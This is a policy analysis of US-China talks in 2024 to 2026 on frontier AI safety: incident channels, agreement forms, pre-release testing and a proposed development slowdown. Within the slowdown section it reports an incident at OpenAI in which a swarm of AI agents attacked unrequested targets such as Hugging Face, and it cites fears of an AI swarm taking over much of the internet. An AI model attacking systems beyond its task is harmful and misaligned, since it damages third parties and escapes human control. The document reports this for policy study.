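# A US-China agreement on frontier AI safety: testing before release, model security and human control of agents

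## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China began official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in May 2024. The talks stalled after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and resumed in 2026, when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. By early December 2026 the talks had produced a standing dialogue and a promise to set up an incident channel, a direct line for each government to alert the other to a serious AI incident. American officials have also described some spoken understandings, chiefly that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither government has published a text that commits it to test advanced models before release, protect them from theft or keep AI agents under human direction.

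The evidence for what Washington and Beijing have agreed varies in strength. A few phrases appear in statements from both governments, others appear only in an American fact sheet, and some come only from a single television interview. A negotiator who treats a television remark as a Chinese commitment may learn during talks that Beijing never made one.

### The technology and its dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As the technology improves, a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

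Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. Some companies therefore keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

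An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. For example, an agent told to find out why a company's website keeps failing might read the server's logs, write and run a test program, and use the result to decide what to try next, all before a person checks on it.

Officials in both countries speak of shared risks, usually without listing them. The debate about frontier models is mostly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an attacker break into a bank or a power grid. A model that is capable enough in biology could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, which would otherwise take trained specialists. In both cases the attacker might use an American model against China or a Chinese model against the United States, so each government has reason to care how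 the other's companies handle their models. Loss of control, which requires no attacker, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whoever built it and whatever they intended.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, but each side published its own summary of the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

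The two delegations disagreed on a good deal, despite the adjective they shared. The American delegation complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American pressure on China's AI industry, including export controls on chips. They also differed on international rules. Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre, while Washington did not endorse that and preferred to talk of building "global consensus" rather than of rules or standards.

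The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led Beijing's delegation, supported by the science ministry and the internet regulator. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led Washington's. Geopolitechs infers that China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. This is one analyst's inference, but the choice of delegates is consistent with it.

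Six months later President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House announced afterwards that the two sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs judged this to be the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed in formal political language that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. It is still their most specific understanding on AI, since it concerns one kind of weapon and one decision.

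For more than a year, the Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the safety talks, though many observers had expected it to do so. During that time, the two governments argued mostly about chips and computing power.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, but the official White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. The summary covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment.

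The American comments on AI came in television interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. He also called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI and said that lead was why China was interested in guardrails, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Trump sounded less sure. He told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails and that "we want to have some", but that it was hard for two competitors to put them on.

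On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had not announced such a dialogue at that point. Both governments said the leaders had discussed AI, but they described the outcome differently. Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, while Guo described a dialogue with the broad aim of developing and governing AI for the common good. Later official accounts kept the word "dialogue" and dropped "protocol".

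The official statements do not support reports by some news aggregators that the two countries signed an AI pact in Beijing. Bessent's use of the word "protocol" may have contributed to these reports, because in diplomacy it can mean a signed agreement, but he was referring to something the two sides still planned to set up.

The mismatch between the two governments' accounts went beyond AI. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their readouts of the whole summit and found that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. Both claimed to have achieved stability, but they meant different things by it. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a more hopeful assessment, concluding that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic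 dialogue.

Over the summer, each side also came up with a reason why the other needed the talks. After Reuters reported on 21 July that officials were planning the dialogue, Chinese state media and commentators concluded that Washington had asked for it because it feared China was pulling ahead, especially as China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). Bessent had attributed Beijing's interest to the American lead. These explanations cannot both be right, and either would make it awkward for a government to be seen making the first concession.

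### New York and Washington, September 2026

On Sunday 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) describes a meeting of economic officials who discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. The National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side in Geneva, but the Treasury represented it in New York. The Chinese representative this time came from the country's economic leadership rather than its foreign ministry.

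Bessent told reporters the next day that the two sides had discussed setting up a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and had agreed to meet again. He was more cautious about the incident channel, describing it as something the United States had proposed. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports these remarks and the disagreement behind them within Trump's team over whether to regulate AI at all. Bessent favoured modest, voluntary guardrails.

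Xi arrived in Washington that week. American lawmakers and AI industry leaders had urged Trump to use the visit to pursue a safety framework. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is", that China took the same position and that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail. Later that day, at the White House, Xi put AI first among the subjects the two countries had to discuss and said that they had the capability and the responsibility to keep its development "always under human control". This did not flatly contradict Trump, since a government can want human control and still oppose limits on development, but it suggested that Xi was not content with the status quo.

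Specialists expected little. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely result was a hotline and a promise of further talks on irritants such as distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Mehta said a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

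The White House published its list of results from Xi Jinping's visit on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the sentences on AI. The two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology, with the next exchange to take place by November. They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Hong Kong news site HK01 went through the fact sheet point by point in *習近平訪美 白宮公布特朗普成果清單 重申美中經貿、AI等合作* (2026), and none of the entries covers testing, model security or autonomous agents.

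China's foreign ministry issued a one-page readout on 26 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* lists the two governments' results together: a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents, discussion of risks and benefits, and a dialogue on AI in November. The ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between their armed forces, which is separate from the AI channel. The American and Chinese accounts of what was agreed on AI are closer here than at any other point in 2026. Both include the incident channel, which is the closest the talks have come to a concrete commitment, although it is a commitment to build something later.

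Washington and Beijing differ on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because "artificial" sounds to him like "fake". The White House says the two countries agreed to use the new term. ANI's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) reports that, according to the fact sheet, the term is for "applicable technologies", but the article does not define these. China's state news agency, Xinhua, still used "AI" in its report on the next summit.

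By "superintelligence" (SI), the administration clearly means today's AI, but researchers have long used the word for a hypothetical system that surpasses humans in every intellectual field. If an agreement required the parties to report "SI incidents" without defining the term, a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could argue that no such system existed yet and that it therefore had nothing to report. A one-line definition in both language versions would settle the matter.

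On the day Xi returned to Beijing, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put the American lead at a year or more. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said. That position is an obstacle to any clause that would let Chinese officials examine American models.

### From Bessent's speech to the Shenzhen summit, November 2026

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that by late October the two sides were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one of the results of the leaders' next meeting, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump's tone had also softened. Shortly before the trip, he told CBS's "60 Minutes", "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks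 can be managed*.

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the talks' purpose on 10 November, in an address to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two countries' systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to a drafter, in which he said the American side expected the two governments to share best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released, lists the incident channel as the third item, through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving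 its models.

Bessent could point to an agreement reached in September on the channel, but he said only that he expected an exchange on testing and human judgment. An exchange of best practices would not require either government to adopt them or to test any models. Bessent also did not mention protecting model weights, although the purpose of the "protocol" in May had been to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

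The phrase about human judgment clearly corresponds to Xi's "under human control", but the reported Chinese accounts of the September and November summits contain no equivalent to the phrase about testing. Beijing may be willing to discuss pre-release testing, but so far only Washington has announced it as a topic. Bessent warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries and told the audience that their interests would not always coincide.

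A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Frudd (2026) quotes him at greater length in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Bessent described the understanding in three different ways during the interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and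 later that there was agreement that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A rule for every military decision would cover much more than a rule for major operations, and Bessent did not indicate which the presidents had accepted. Frudd asked the White House for more information but had received no answer by publication.

Xinhua's account, which Rediff (2026) quotes alongside Bessent's, is shorter and more general. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and to keep AI under human control. The quoted words report what Xi urged and don't mention military decisions, so the claim that human control applies to them comes only from Bessent. Human control appears in some form in both accounts, as it did in Lima and again in Washington.

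Trump made a broader claim at the White House on 20 November, when he told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that no details followed about what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In an NBC interview, covered by Reuters and the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, he said that he and Xi both saw some basic safety mechanisms as a good thing. Asked what these would involve, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, so the guardrails probably remain undefined.

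Chinese state media reported the announcement somewhat cautiously. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) presented the agreement as a possibility, reporting that Trump had said the two countries *could* work together on safeguards. It also quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who thought the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent had made a similar point to CNBC, separating the AI race, in which "we must stay ahead", from the question of human involvement in military operations.

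Trump and Xi adopted one joint text in Shenzhen, a declaration on peace issued together with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Its four points cover strategic stability, international security, supplies of petroleum products and reform of the United Nations, but not AI. Because Russia was a party, the omission is weak evidence about the bilateral talks. Still, the summit that brought the boldest claims about AI produced no joint text on the subject. It is also unclear from public accounts of the summit whether officials held the exchange on testing that Bessent had expected.

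### The meeting planned for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again on 14 and 15 December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Trump told Fox News at the start of the month that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AI may be on the agenda, but the evidence is thin and second-hand. The German investors' article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) cites the South China Morning Post for a list of topics that includes AI regulation, trade and Taiwan, with tariffs as the possible result.

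The trade truce that the two countries reached in South Korea in October 2025 expires on 10 January 2027, but neither government has announced a date by which the incident channel must be working. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes a new dispute over rare earths and the treatment of American companies in the days before the meeting.

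## Choosing the scope and form of an agreement

Before officials can draft a clause on testing or incidents, they have to decide how many subjects the agreement should cover and how firmly it should bind the two countries. These decisions affect each other because a binding text takes longer to negotiate as it covers more subjects. The two countries could make a promise to staff a telephone line binding within months, but a binding promise to limit what AI companies build would probably take years and an act of Congress.

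### Five forms, from weakest to strongest

| Form | Whom it binds | What US law requires | Time needed | How it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of practices | Nobody | No new authority, though secrecy and export laws limit what officials may share | Weeks | One side stops attending |
| Parallel national rules | Companies, each under its own country's law | An executive order for voluntary measures, usually an act of Congress for compulsory ones | Months for an order, often years for a statute | Either country changes its own rules and owes the other no notice |
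| Political declaration | The leaders, by reputation only | The president's approval; the State Department reports important texts to Congress | One summit | A later leader ignores it |
| Executive agreement | Both governments, under international law | A power the president already has from the Constitution or a statute; the State Department sends the text to Congress | Months | A president withdraws, normally after notice |
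| Treaty with verification | Both governments, with inspections or other checks | The consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and usually a statute to carry it out | Years | A president withdraws after notice, as presidents have done without asking the Senate |

In November, Bessent announced an exchange of practices. Such an exchange needs little preparation, but officials may be unable to share the most useful information. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for judging whether a model has advanced cyber abilities, and the benchmark it uses is classified, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies on both sides. American officials could explain their general methods to Chinese officials, but they probably could not disclose the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous.

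Under parallel national rules, each government regulates its own companies for its own reasons and tells the other what it has done. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested the word "parallel", and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adopts it. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, already requires developers of large language models to undergo security assessments, and its registration system is the main clearance for generative AI services. The American order of 2 June, by contrast, only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. A later president could quickly cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office.

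The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the obvious model for a political declaration. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. Each had already decided to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, so neither was relying on the other's promise. Declarations are less reliable when a country would gain by breaking them. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. By 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China had broken the understanding, which included no procedure for settling such disputes.

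The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 rested on an executive agreement, a short memorandum that took effect the day the two sides signed it. The incident channel could take the same form. However, an executive agreement binds governments, not the companies that own the most advanced American models. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a president could not turn a treaty obligation into domestic law without Congress. A president who promised China that every American frontier model would undergo testing would need a new statute, or an existing one broad enough to require it. The government has already applied export control law broadly. On 12 June it used that law to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, two models made by the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic took Fable off the market for a time. That gave Washington a way to interrupt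 a release, but export control law contains no general duty to test.

A treaty can be agreed quickly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, and the Senate approved it the following month. The negotiators had left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors, and banned only tests that each country could detect from a distance. Training an AI model produces no fallout for other countries to detect, so a treaty on AI would need checks that nobody has yet agreed on.

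Finding 67 votes in the Senate would also be hard. In May, Semafor asked three senators about merely talking to China. James Lankford, a Republican, was in favour. Andy Kim, a Democrat, wanted to see the details first. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted as a partner and expected theft of intellectual property.

Congress may have to approve some clauses whatever form the agreement takes. A 1961 law bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Drafters who want a quick executive agreement should therefore put limits on weapons in a separate text.

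### Exchanging information or striking a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would go no further than the weakest form of agreement, regular meetings of technical experts. The meetings would cover a short list of dangers: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and unreliable models that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's policy of publishing model weights. MacCarthy and Schonander reject binding commitments and even shared norms for now, because they think the two governments must rebuild some trust before they can agree on red lines or limits on releases.

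Their case is strongest for dangers that a country can reduce at home, because a government that tests models to protect its own power grid has reason to continue whatever the other side does. The case is weaker for dangers from abroad. American testing does not protect an American hospital from criminals who have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model. If Beijing saw little reason of its own to hold the model back, Washington would have to offer it something to do so. An exchange could also go on for years without changing either country's practice. To detect this, the agreement could ask each side to report, at every meeting, one test or safeguard it had changed since the last.

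Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the two countries will eventually need a bargain that puts some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. He expects Beijing to use any talks now to get closer to the American frontier. He would keep the dialogue to safety and tighten export controls at the same time, so that China came to see limits on American AI as worth making concessions for. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI, so he does not see the Lima statement as a template.

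McGuire's main evidence is the Geneva meeting, where, by his account and Brookings's, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. Asia Society blames both sides, because neither relied on institutions that could test frontier models. China's complaints about chips at the meeting show what Beijing wanted to discuss, but they are weaker evidence that it would break a safety agreement.

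McGuire writes that any agreement today would be impossible to verify, yet he expects China to obey a later one out of fear that superior American models would detect cheating. He does not explain how a better model would find a hidden training run. A larger lead might also make American politicians less willing to accept the modest constraints that he regards as part of the bargain.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has proposed something between an exchange and a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his plan for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and use by non-state actors, but they think it is too ambitious for the next phase of talks. Some of these red lines would be much harder to accept than others. Both governments want to keep terrorists from making pathogens, so they would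 give up little by agreeing to one there. A red line on cyber operations or model theft would restrict their own intelligence services, which seldom admit to an operation. If one government publicly accused the other of breaking such a clause, the accused would probably deny it, and they would have no agreed way to establish the facts.

Chinese scholars have mostly argued for a narrow agenda too. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views published around the time of the Beijing summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred to focus on specific problems where the two countries' interests overlap. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University named several: cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and the use of AI in nuclear command. Like the Brookings authors, Cai did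 not want safety talks to become a way of restricting open-weight models.

Reciprocity matters most to Cai. She argues that the two countries should exchange incident reports and testing methods, but that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Writing the definitions jointly would meet much of this objection. Access to models is harder to settle. American evaluators can download and test most leading Chinese models without needing permission, because the companies publish the weights. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with the strongest American models, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Equal access would therefore change far more for American companies than for Chinese ones, while leaving access out of the agreement would preserve an American advantage. Both governments could most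 easily accept an agreement to exchange methods and results, but not models.

Beijing has made an agreement harder to draft by leaving its aims vague. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wrote that China asks for substantive technical talks but had not publicly set out a clear agenda, so Americans were proposing many of the items. She also asked Washington to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. She suggested a modest first step, in which each side would name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

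### The dispute over a slowdown

Nobody in these debates wants a first agreement to limit AI development directly, but some want the two governments to discuss the pace of development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". Before the September meetings, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, took up the idea in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

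On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the best-known argument for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was advancing much faster because companies had begun using it to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that during an incident at OpenAI, another American developer, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

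Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Outside assessors working inside the companies would confirm this. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally the United States and its allies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn what goes wrong by studying them.

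The second essay, dated 30 November, outlined American legislation based on the idea. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the proposals, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and keep its export controls.

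Washington's main objection is that the United States would slow down alone. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, four days before the first essay. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump's answer to Amodei was "whoever wins AI wins".

Beijing objected for nearly the opposite reason. In the first essay, Amodei also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. The plan gives China little reason to think otherwise. Chinese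 companies would accept a slower pace while American controls kept them behind, and their only gain would be a lower risk of disaster.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes an assumption behind Bessent's objection. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They copy outputs, reuse methods that American companies have proved and hire people who draw on the same ideas. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would set the United States back more, but perhaps less than people expect. If each step forward takes ten times the computing power of the last, a company that gave up half of its computing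 power would fall about a third of a step short.

These estimates concern only the American lead, in an industry that keeps much of its work secret. If they are right, Washington could slow its own companies without waiting for Beijing to sign, and the agreement need not include the slowdown. That would weaken the argument that China makes American caution impossible. An American slowdown would not reduce the risk that a Chinese company loses control of a model, which is a reason to keep the subject in the talks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

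To get around the deadlock, the Center for American Progress suggested that the two governments start by agreeing on what counts as a "genuine security threat" from a frontier model, since such a threat would later justify slowing down. Before the September talks, a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had set out as principles for talking with the United States that the two sides should distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition, and that the United States should first show that its rules applied equally to its own companies. The think tank also proposed an emergency line, a working group on pacing, a joint declaration that safety research should be public and a statement by the two presidents. Of these proposals, the presidents took up only the emergency line in September.

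A definition is a sensible starting point because a clause tied to a specific danger is easier to accept than one tied to speed. The clause could still fail quietly if it refers only to a "serious threat", since each government could decide that its own companies' models fall below that threshold. The failure would become clear if models became measurably more dangerous and neither side invoked the clause.

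The think tank is too generous in considering CCTV's second principle mostly met. It cites investigations by American states and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. A Chinese negotiator would notice that neither is a federal rule.

### Who would negotiate

Choosing the delegates is difficult because neither government has a body that can both test a frontier model and decide what happens next. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap. The table lists the main bodies on each side.

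| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department; National Nuclear Security Administration, for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of AI and other institutes |
| Cyber defence, intelligence and the military | National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Office of the National Cyber Director, Defense Department | Ministry of State Security, Ministry of Public Security, People's Liberation Army |
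| Technology and industry | Commerce Department, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | National Development and Reform Commission, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Regulating AI services | No single body | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Economic talks | Treasury, under Bessent | Vice-premier He Lifeng |

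CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the American government. It has only voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it cannot block a release. It also has little political protection. The White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Bessent has the president's confidence, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and few staff working on it.

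China's foreign ministry can speak for the country abroad but cannot give orders to the regulators, the security services or the army. The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes rather than a government agency. The network does not test models itself, although several members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of AI, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make inviting it awkward.

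Xiao uses the same phrase for a different gap. She thinks companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the best knowledge, while government has the power to act. If she is right, reorganising the agencies will not be enough, and the companies' engineers will have to take part in some form.

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has drawn up the most detailed design for a standing dialogue, with help from OpenAI's Astra model, though he doubts that politics will allow it. Bessent and He Lifeng would lead the dialogue, which would meet four times a year, preferably in Geneva, and working groups would continue between meetings. Each two-day meeting would have sessions for the leaders, senior officials and technical experts. Companies would advise the governments but not negotiate. Bishop insists on including China's security ministries and armed forces because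 civilian regulators could not make promises about the most serious military or cyber risks.

Bishop's plan handles authority better than focus. It names more than 30 government bodies, including labour ministries and stock market regulators, and its agenda runs from nuclear command to unemployment. Not all of these bodies would attend every session, but such a broad agenda would let either side put off model testing by discussing easier subjects. A smaller team would probably do better, with Bessent and He making decisions, CAISI and two or three Chinese institutes doing the technical work, and one official on each side carrying proposals between them. The delegate lists would give early warning, because a meeting where nobody has ever tested a frontier model can produce only general statements.

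Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and produce several linked arrangements: technical channels, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures. This fits the legal forms fairly well, because the experts could exchange practices while the governments put the incident channel into an executive agreement, and neither would have to wait for a treaty.

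### Two countries or many

China favours the United Nations as the forum for AI rules, and in July it also launched its own body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Cai likewise argues that a few technological powers should not make the rules alone and that developing countries must have a say. The Trump administration rejects global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

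Some American companies favour a third arrangement, a group of friendly countries. OpenAI called in September for a US-led coalition on common standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*), and Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate before they approach China. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a pathogen designed with AI, or a model out of control, would harm members and non-members alike. A coalition could still settle technical standards sooner than a larger group, but China would then face finished American rules, which Cai says Beijing would refuse.

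Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which is an advantage over a coalition of democracies. But the G20 works by consensus, so Washington could strip out anything that looked like a global rule. The G20 also does not make binding law, so the compact would at most be a political declaration.

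A bilateral agreement would be quicker to negotiate than a multilateral one and would cover most of the companies at the frontier. It would also suit commitments that involve sharing secrets, such as incident reports, which neither government would want to circulate among 20 others. It could do little about copies of open-weight models already running in third countries. The two sides could begin with a bilateral text and let others join later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took a similar route. Three governments negotiated it in 1963 and opened it to every other state, and more than 100 joined.

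## Agreeing on tests before a model is released

Both countries already examine advanced models before release, but for different reasons. American testers look mainly for abilities that threaten national security, and companies take part voluntarily. China requires companies to go through a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public, under rules first written to control online content. A clause on pre-release testing would have to make results from the two systems comparable. Its drafters would need to decide which models it covers, which dangers to test for, who runs the tests, how much dangerous ability is too much, what a company must do when its model exceeds that limit, and what each government tells the other.

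### Voluntary tests in the United States

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as Avcıoğlu reported in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (2026). Developers often give the centre a version with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

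OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their agreements at about the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the tests mainly cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

The centre has since weakened. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November the US centre was still not publishing its results. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics told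 AP that politics could affect the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre money and influence. Chinese officials would want to know whether an American test result came from technicians or from the president's staff.

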